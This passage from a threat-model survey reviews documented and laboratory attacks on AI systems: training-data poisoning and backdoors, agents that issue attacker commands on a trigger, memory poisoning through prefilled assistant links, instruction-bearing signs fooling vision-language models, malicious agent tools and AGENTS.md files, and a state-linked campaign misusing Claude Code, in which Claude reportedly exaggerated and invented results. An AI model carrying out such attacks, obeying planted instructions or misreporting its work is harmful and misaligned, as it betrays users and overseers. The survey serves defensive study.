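Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, observed that a large body of work assumed access to the training data, and asked how an outsider could get it. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains expire, and whoever buys one controls the images that later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with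 hundreds of millions of images.

To test what an attacker could do by controlling some of the domains that host a dataset's images, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. They chose images with suitable captions on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The attack made a model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60 percent of the time, and made a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90 percent of the time.

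Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to lower the figure.

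The team also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. After the team disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of their images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. This check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a site owner resizes a picture. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

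### The 250-document result

Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter small shares of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

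The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text barely weakened the backdoor.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. But fine-tuning data is much harder for an outsider to reach than the public web. The researchers suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write it, and note that few people have studied whether this is feasible.

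Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during pretraining, but it is a poor stand-in for data theft. A user would notice it immediately, and producing it doesn't require the model to choose a tool, find a file or send anything to the right address. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

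### Backdoors that make an agent act

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a more harmful behavior. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that write terminal commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker-controlled script. The simulated attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the model, its post-training or its harness.

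The backdoor survived post-training. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens. An "ordinary" trigger is a file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type anyway. A "rare" trigger is an unusual string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Prompts where at least one of 32 tries worked | Single tries that worked |
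|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | Ordinary | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | Rare | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 50,000 | Rare | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | Rare | 1.4% | 0.07% |

An attempt counted as a success if the agent wrote the command, so a harness that blocks unknown downloads could still have prevented the harm.

The attack never worked in five runs with 250 documents across the three model sizes, so the number that was enough for gibberish was not enough for this action. A fixed count also did not predict the outcome. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these low-dose settings, so chance may explain some of the differences. At a constant share of 0.1 percent, larger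 models were more vulnerable, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a model the size of a leading commercial one.

### When the share still matters

The attacker's goal also affects whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Doubling the number made little difference because the share stayed at 40 percent. An attacker who controls that much of the data is probably supplying the dataset, not adding a few documents to someone else's.

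An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything also needs a substantial share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss of quality followed approximately

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. In this setting, adding clean data dilutes the damage.

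But clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests mentioned other names or no name, the model gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

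Their explanation is that the model can't learn from the poisoned examples alone whether the hidden trait belongs to the name or to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that it belongs to the name. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself could therefore find nothing wrong, then activate the backdoor by mixing in clean data. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

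### Getting the documents into the training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an outsider would succeed by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4 percent of crawled pages. When they simulated adding their own text, 71.9 percent of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the developers' quality filters. Overall,

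0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages at that rate. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. By the same calculation, 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million pages, and 500,000 would take about 385 million.

Even the smallest figure may be too favorable to the attacker. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words of normal prose, while the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the text, as some developers do with their training data, the gibberish attack disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. They posted nothing on real websites and tested one openly published set of filters, so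 the odds for a commercial model could be quite different.

Later training can also weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments favoring one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after clean post-training. Larger models kept less of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. This may be because clean post-training data contains many ordinary comparisons and opinions but almost never the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn a backdoor.

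### Poisoning an agent's memory

An attacker can change an agent's memory, the notes it saves in one conversation and reads in later ones, without touching the training data. Suppose a stranger's email leads the office assistant to save a note that an outside law firm reviews all contracts. A month later, an employee asks the assistant to send a contract for review, and the assistant sends it to the stranger.

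An attacker without direct access to an agent's memory can still alter it by getting the agent to write to it. Microsoft (2026) lists three ways to do this: a link that opens an assistant with a request already filled in, instructions hidden in a document or web page that the assistant reads, and a request that the attacker persuades the user to paste.

Benchmarks often don't test whether an attacker can plant bad notes in an agent's memory. In the tests that Ruan and colleagues used, each task starts with memory that is already contaminated. That is a sensible way to measure whether an agent acts on bad notes, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to plant. Their defense cut the success rate of memory attacks to 6.7 percent. If only one in five attempts to plant a note succeeded, the overall success rate on a given task would be about 1.3 percent.

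A rate per task can also understate the danger, because the note stays. If it had an independent 6.7 percent chance of working on each of 20 later tasks, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.067)²⁰ ≈ 75%

If an attacker had a one-in-five chance of planting the note, the attack would succeed about 15 percent of the time. To estimate the risk, a tester needs to know how often planting works, how long notes last and how many tasks retrieve them.

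### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft's report describes memory poisoning outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional notes in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many were behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

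All of the senders were real businesses, not criminals or hackers. They needed a website, one click from the visitor, and free software that its makers advertised as a way to get AI assistants to mention a site. They didn't need the model's weights or any knowledge of a particular user.

This attacker doesn't fit neatly into the data-only access category, because the company writes text that the assistant receives as the user's own request. A defense that treats outside content as suspect might not apply to that text.

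Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether anyone received a worse recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior. The report's most alarming scenarios, such as a business that fails after following poisoned investment advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these links. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) compares the practice to search-engine optimization and expects it to become "big business".

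### Assumed and documented attackers

| Source | What the attacker can do | Cost or effort | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most academic poisoning attacks, according to Grosse and colleagues | Alter more than 1% of the training data | Access usually presumed | None; research attacks |
| Carlini and colleagues | Buy expired domains listed in a dataset | $60 for 0.01% of the images | None; no real case found |
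| Souly and colleagues | Place 250 documents in pretraining data | Perhaps 100,000 to 1 million web pages, according to Graf and colleagues | None; laboratory test |
| Hu and colleagues | Place 2,500 to 500,000 documents in pretraining data | About 1.9 million to 385 million web pages at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated | None; laboratory test |
| Ruan and colleagues | Start with a contaminated memory | Outside the test | None; benchmark |
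| Microsoft | Get a user to click a prepared link | Free software and a website | None documented |

The companies Microsoft observed had far less access than most attackers in the research papers, and a more modest goal. They wanted assistants to mention them in future answers, and they could succeed even if only a few of the planted notes stayed in memory. By contrast, an attacker who wants to steal one company's contracts needs a particular assistant to save the note, recall it at the right moment and have permission to send the files.

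As with prompt injection, some harm may have gone unrecorded. Grosse and colleagues mention that one of their earlier studies reported real-world cases of poisoning, so the absence of cases in two image datasets doesn't rule them out. A user who gets a biased recommendation may never suspect that a button they clicked weeks earlier caused it. Backdoors are even harder to find, since the poisoned agents Hu and colleagues built performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

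## Attackers in the physical world

An attacker can reach an agent through its sensors, without going through its training data, memory or inbox. Some attackers with physical access change only what the sensors pick up, for example by putting up a sign where a delivery robot will see it. Others can handle the machine itself and can break it, open it or carry it away.

A sign left for a robot resembles text planted in an email, but it has to work at distances, angles and light levels that the attacker doesn't control. Someone also has to put up each sign, so one person can't cover 10,000 streets in the afternoon it would take to email 10,000 companies.

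### Which agents are exposed

The agents most exposed to altered surroundings use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives autonomous driving, emergency landing by drones and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as examples. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds video surveillance and assistants that guide people around a shopping mall. An agent that reads a computer screen is similarly exposed, although an attacker who controls a web page on that screen doesn't need physical access. The office assistant is exposed through the mailroom's scanner.

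The damage a misleading sign can do depends on what the model controls. According to Ling and colleagues, vision-language models in cars mostly describe and interpret road scenes, because they are too slow for safety-critical control. A sign that fools such a model might make it describe the scene wrongly without changing how the car drives.

Most of the documented interference involves robotaxis, which differ from the agents in these papers. Kumar and colleagues classify 44 of their records as physical systems that don't use generative AI, and count realized harm in 43 of them. Robotaxi incidents are good evidence of how people treat machines in public, but they don't show how a language model would respond to the same treatment.

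### Patterns tuned to a model

Much of the older research concerns patches, printed patterns that an attacker optimizes until a model misreads the scene. The optimization usually relies on gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights or a good substitute. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to them. They concluded that making patches requires sophisticated knowledge of both machine learning and the particular model. They also found that on video, a patch brings the model close to the attacker's goal in some frames and does almost nothing in others.

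Patches and similar attacks on traffic signs have done poorly against commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four car models. Only 2 of 30 tests (6.67 percent) had any effect, compared with a success rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. One likely reason is that commercial systems often keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it in later frames doesn't help.

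Patches also seem weak against vision-language models. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built one for a simulated drone that had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. They had the model's weights, but the patch succeeded only 10 percent of the time when it covered 5.5 percent of the image, and 40 percent of the time when it covered 64 percent. An attacker could hardly put up a patch that large unnoticed. This test used a single older model, and researchers have since designed patches for the models that control robot arms and similar machines. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several such attacks that were tested physically and others tested only in simulation.

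### Signs that give instructions

A vision-language model can read text, so an attacker can write an instruction on a sign instead of using an adversarial pattern. Burbano and colleagues mostly studied signs of this kind. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5, on three tasks using simulated or recorded images. They then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. An attack on the car succeeded if the model's output directed it to go ahead.

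The table shows how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted. In the first three rows, the attacker had not used the test images to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses its next action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
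| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often made the attacker's preferred choice with no sign present, so its rates with a sign overstate the sign's effect. The robot-car rates come from photographs taken under varied conditions, and they measure how often the model gave wrong commands, not how often the car crashed. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by a command to move forward because the sign suggested it was safe. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be harder to redirect.

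The attacker in these tests could query the same model and knew its system prompt, but did not have its weights. The weights would have added little, since a sign the researchers refined with InternVL's gradients performed about as well as one they designed through queries alone.

Knowing the task helped the attacker more. For the police-car search, the attacker labeled an ordinary car with text that matched the description given to the drone. All the results assume that the attacker knows the task, which Burbano and colleagues justify by noting that product documents often disclose it and that it can leak.

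The attacker also needs some idea of what the camera will see. A sign tuned to one known view of the roofs fooled GPT-4o 84 percent of the time on that view and 48 percent of the time on new ones. A sign tuned to several views at once fooled it 73 percent of the time on known views and 71 percent of the time on new ones.

How much the sign's colors matter depends on the task. On the landing task, plain black-and-white lettering with well-chosen words fooled GPT-4o only 25.5 percent of the time. In the police-car search it worked 87 percent of the time, close to the 92 percent for a fully tuned sign. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, it worked 66 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a fully tuned sign. The researchers considered only ten candidate texts, to save queries, so finding good wording doesn't require a large search.

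Ling and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much less. This attacker may know the name of the model or product, but can't rent, copy or probe the target device and doesn't know what its user will ask. The attacker tests candidate texts on vision-language models beforehand and puts the best one where the target's camera is likely to capture it. The attacks succeeded 70 to 98 percent of the time across ten models in simulation, and more than 80 percent of the time on a ground vehicle with a camera. Some of these successes were wrong answers to questions about a scene, which is a less demanding test than making a machine do something dangerous.

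Some experiments leave out the physical part. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a printed notice for a robot, but its experiments pass the notice's text directly to the language model. The paper treats its success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the signs.

An agent can't safely ignore all unexpected text around it, because a self-driving car that did so would also ignore a handwritten notice that a bridge is out. Burbano and colleagues point out that an agent in a household, where the people are known, could demand proof of who is giving an instruction, but an agent on a public street could not. They want an agent to judge whether an instruction makes sense given where it is and what it is doing.

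### Traffic cones in San Francisco and Denver

Driverless cars must also obey traffic cones, and in 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped empty robotaxis by placing cones on their hoods. A car with a cone on its hood flashed its lights and stayed where it was until someone removed it. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* attributes dozens of these "conings" over a few months to an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel. The group objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, and timed its campaign to a state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand.

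The cones stopped each car only briefly. Mission Local watched the group one night and reported that the activists stopped one car from each company within 45 minutes, and that company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet. But the activists wanted attention as much as they wanted to stop cars, and they got national news coverage.

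Cones still worked three years later. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his own car in front of a Waymo, surrounds it with cones and throws eggs at it. Police link him to about 30 incidents since Waymo started service there in September, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). Waymo put its losses at roughly $2,000. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage, though they were still collecting evidence.

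Nothing in these accounts suggests that the people involved knew anything about the models inside the cars. They knew that a cone stops a car, which anyone can learn by trying it. Even the reason this works is unclear from outside. Tangermann suggests both that the cars treat cones as marking a closed area and that the cones block their cameras. Neither company answered questions about it from NPR, the US public radio network whose story KQED republished.

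*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) had found a similar weakness through much more laborious research. It analyzed the code of open-source driving software and showed in simulation that two cardboard boxes beside a road, outside the lane, could make a car stop permanently. Ziwen Wan, who worked on the paper, told NPR that developers make the software as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. An attacker can therefore stop such a car by triggering this caution. Making it take a particular wrong action is harder, because the attacker has to overcome the caution.

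The cones also show that an assumption meant to make an attacker realistic can exclude real attackers. To keep their attacker realistic, Burbano and colleagues do not allow it to touch the vehicle. That rule would exclude the San Francisco activists, who touched every car they put a cone on.

### Tampering with the hardware

Most documented attacks on hardware are plain destruction. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people vandalized five Waymo cars and set some of them on fire. Fortune (2025) reported that nobody was riding in the cars and that Waymo withdrew its service from downtown in response. Waymo told LAist that it believed the protesters had not set out to target the cars, which had just been nearby. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a later case of vandalism that left a passenger "helpless and in grave danger".

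A more skilled attacker could use the hardware to learn about the model or alter it. How much they gain depends on where the model runs. If a robot stores its model on board unencrypted, someone who steals the robot may be able to copy the weights and become a white-box attacker against every robot of the same type. If the robot sends its camera images to a model in a data center, the thief gets the robot's hardware and perhaps a login, but not the weights. Researchers also study subtler methods, such as flipping bits in a computer's memory or inferring a model's design from a chip's power use. None of the robotaxi incidents involved attacks like these.

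To attack the office assistant physically, an attacker would need to get into the building or the vendor's data center. Anyone who can do that can probably steal the contracts without involving the assistant.

### Why pattern attacks are missing from the record

There seems to be no public record of anyone outside research using a tuned pattern against a driverless car or a robot. Such attacks may be impractical or not worth the trouble, or they may be going unnoticed.

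The tests on commercial cars support the view that at least the published patterns are impractical. But attacks succeeded in two of the 30 tests, and a determined attacker could look for a car model and sign type where an attack works reliably. A better test would have skilled teams attack current vehicles and robots under ordinary conditions, without access to the weights, and would measure what the machine does instead of what its model outputs. If those attacks repeatedly failed, that would be good evidence that patterns are impractical. Signs bearing instructions already look practical against some vision-language models, so their absence from the record needs another explanation, possibly that few machines on public streets yet use such models to decide where to go.

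Low reward explains more of what people have actually done. Evtimov and colleagues argue that a threat model should compare what attackers stand to gain with the resources they need, and that cruder attacks are more likely and just as hard to defend against. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone, so they have no reason to learn gradient-based attacks. A tuned pattern or sign would be worth the effort only to someone who wants to cause a specific wrong action, such as a thief who wants a drone to land with its cargo.

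Researchers could test this explanation. If operators taught their cars to cope with cones, or if robots began carrying valuable goods, some attackers should switch to more sophisticated methods. Early signs would be criminals selling printed patterns or police finding them in a suspect's possession. If the rewards rose and nobody switched, it would look more likely that attackers avoid these methods because they are impractical.

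Attacks could also go unnoticed. A cone on a hood is obvious, but a car that misreads a doctored sign looks like it made an ordinary mistake, and robotaxis make many mistakes without being attacked. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. An attacker could also remove the evidence by showing the message on a portable display and then deleting it, as Burbano and colleagues describe.

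Operators could investigate this using their own recordings. They could take the footage from before each unexplained maneuver, digitally remove any unusual sign or pattern, and run the software again. If the car's decision changed, the object probably caused it, although an advertisement or a piece of graffiti could do the same by accident. A search that found nothing would also be informative. If investigators checked a random sample of *n* unexplained maneuvers and found no attacks, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below

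3 / *n*

With 3,000 maneuvers, that would be 0.1 percent. The calculation assumes that the investigators would recognize an attack, which is doubtful for a pattern designed to look like dirt or wear. It also requires footage and logs that only the operators have.

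## Attackers who hold a component, a credential or an account

Many documented attacks involving agents fit none of the four access levels. In some, the attacker supplied part of the agent's software. In others, the attacker used someone else's login or was a customer with an account. These attackers don't need access to the model's weights, and many don't need to plant text for an agent to read.

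- A *component attacker* writes or alters part of the harness, such as the add-on that the office assistant uses to send mail. The attacker's code runs whenever the assistant uses the add-on, with whatever permissions the company gave it.
- A *credential attacker* holds a valid password, key or login token that belongs to someone else. With an employee's password, they can type requests to the assistant as that employee, or skip the assistant and open the mailbox.
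- An *attacking user* has their own account and directs the agent against a third party. They choose the task, read the replies and can build their own harness around the model.

A hostile add-on can do damage after the model has finished, whereas a stranger's email has no effect unless the model acts on it. An attacker logged in as an employee doesn't have to trick the model into accepting an outsider's instruction, because the assistant is supposed to do what the employee asks.

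### A mail tool that copied the mail

An attacker published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the package, the attacker had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. The 16th added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025.

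The model could not have detected the extra recipient, because the tool added it after the model had supplied the right recipient and text, then returned confirmation that the message had been sent. A company that carefully inspected any of the tool's first 15 versions would also have found nothing wrong.

Postmark confirmed that the package was stealing users' email and said the company had no connection with it. Postmark had not published its own version on npm, which left the name free for an impostor.

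Nobody has established how much mail the attacker received. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20 percent were in active use, which would mean about 300 organizations. It then guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

300 × 10 = 3,000 and 300 × 50 = 15,000

emails a day. Only the download count is a measurement. ThaiCERT puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, flagged the package nine days after the hostile version came out. At Koi's guessed rates, the attacker would have received between 27,000 and 135,000 emails in that time. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, so it has a reason to make the danger sound large. But the theft could also have continued for longer, because deleting a package from npm doesn't remove it from the computers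 where people have installed it.

### Fake skills and tampered packages

The postmark-mcp attacker built trust in a single package over 15 versions, while a 2026 campaign called FakeGit relied on volume. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. More than 800 of them posed as tool servers or as skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. These fakes appeared more than 600 times in public catalogs of AI tools and delivered malware called SmartLoader.

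Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but only about a tenth of the repositories were fake skills or tool servers. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* also notes that not every download led to an infection. It gives a higher count of over 1,400 repositories, apparently because it includes other kinds of AI tools. The campaign could also reach users through their agents, since an agent looking for a new tool might find a fake one and recommend it.

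An attacker can also tamper with a package that many people already use. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites a secondary report on LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models. According to that report, tampered versions were available for three hours and were downloaded about 47,000 times, almost 30 times the total ThaiCERT gives for postmark-mcp.

Sometimes a trusted name is unregistered, so anyone can claim it. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI agents that visit them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers at an Israeli startup who scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors and other large companies. On 120 of the sites, these files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful and uploaded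 harmless test packages, and within an hour a machine had run one and contacted their server. A criminal could have done the same without hacking any of the 120 websites.

### Instruction files in October 2026

Coding agents look for instruction files in the folder where they start. A common one is AGENTS.md, which might explain how to test a project. Agents treat its contents as orders, so an attacker who can write to the file has more authority over the agent than one who plants text in a web page. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September 2026 if it finds no instruction file of its own.

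In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder. According to its *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a known malicious package. The company's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

The report combines a real attempt with several demonstrations:

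| Part of the report | Status |
|---|---|
| A hostile file led an agent to start installing malware on a customer's computer | Real attempt, blocked |
| A web page put such a file in the downloads folder | Demonstrated; nobody knows how the customer's file arrived |
| OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed the attacker's file in more than 90% of tests | Demonstrated on an isolated machine |
| Claude Code gave up a login token in about half of tests | Demonstrated with a file that Forever Security wrote |

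By the definitions of Kumar and colleagues, the customer's case would be an attack in the wild with no realized harm.

Even a successful installation might have done little. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the package belongs to a campaign that infects Windows computers, but the planted file used a macOS feature to install it. Most of the Codex tests replaced the malware with a harmless program, and the company ran the real package only once.

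The user has to start an agent in the downloads folder for the attack to work, although Forever Security says nobody has to click anything or make a mistake. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox show a notification when a page saves a file there. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder. That figure counts companies, so it doesn't show how many employees do this or how often. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and nobody has independently checked its figures.

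There may have been other attempts that month. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) says the security company JFrog found 42 repositories containing hostile AGENTS.md files. The report is secondhand and mentions no victims.

### Settings and connectors that run commands

Instructions in an AGENTS.md file take effect only if the agent reads and follows them, but other project files can make the surrounding software run a command without involving the model.

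Kodathala lists two flaws that gave attackers this kind of control. One, CVE-2025-6514, was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity and affected a connector that links agents to remote tool servers. The connector took information that a server sent during login and passed it to the user's operating system without checking it. An attacker who got someone to connect to a hostile server could run commands on that person's computer.

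CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code rated 8.7, let a project run commands before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code treated settings inside the project as if the user had chosen them. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to know how Claude Code handled those settings and get the victim to open the project.

Kodathala presents these flaws as evidence that such failures are "documented in production". Both were in products that people were using, but he cites no victim of either.

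Criminals use hostile settings files. Google Cloud describes one, hidden in a project posing as a coding challenge, that would have downloaded and run the attacker's code. Security software missed the file for several days after someone uploaded it for scanning. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed the file was malicious, and Google connected it to an attacker it was already tracking.

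SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a more ambitious case, a self-spreading program called Miasma. Miasma's author linked one piece of malware to seven kinds of settings file, covering coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini as well as ordinary programming tools. Opening a project or installing its packages could be enough to start the malware. An attacker with this coverage doesn't need to know which of the tools a victim uses, or which language model.

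### Stolen keys and tokens

A stolen credential can let an attacker use a model, access the systems an agent works with, or both. Programs usually identify themselves to a hosted model with an API key, a long secret string. A thief with the key can send queries that the provider will attribute to the key's owner, who will probably have to pay for them.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes several intrusions by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. The attackers stole victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain, which they breached.

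The criminals found many of their credentials through large-scale searches. One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. A second search collected GitHub access tokens. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to that operator began with credentials from these two searches.

Login tokens can be more valuable than AI keys because they give access to a company's other systems. Another member of the group broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, an attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

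A thief with tokens like these could take the contracts from the company's file storage without contacting the office assistant. The more systems a company connects to its assistant, the more tokens it has to protect.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

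The operators were Claude's users. They built a harness that connected Claude Code to standard, freely available tools for testing network security. Their software divided each intrusion into small tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude, so each task looked legitimate by itself. They also claimed to work for security companies and to be using Claude to help test their clients' defenses.

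Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

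AI CERTs says that some researchers, whom it doesn't name, urge caution because the campaign has had little independent validation. Anthropic's report makes validation difficult because it identifies no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could look for in their own records. It bases the 80 to 90 percent estimate on the pace and volume of requests, but doesn't explain the calculation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders need AI systems like Claude. But the report is embarrassing for a company that promotes its models as safe, and Anthropic had access to logs that outsiders lack. Its account is good evidence that the campaign took place, but weaker evidence for the exact division of labor.

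The group's members were themselves the users of what Kodathala calls "hijacked coding agents". Measures that protect a user from outsiders do nothing when the user is the attacker.

Later figures from the company suggest that misuse by customers is common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Eighty percent had misused Claude Code. Most had used Claude to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware, and only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so more careful attackers may be missing.

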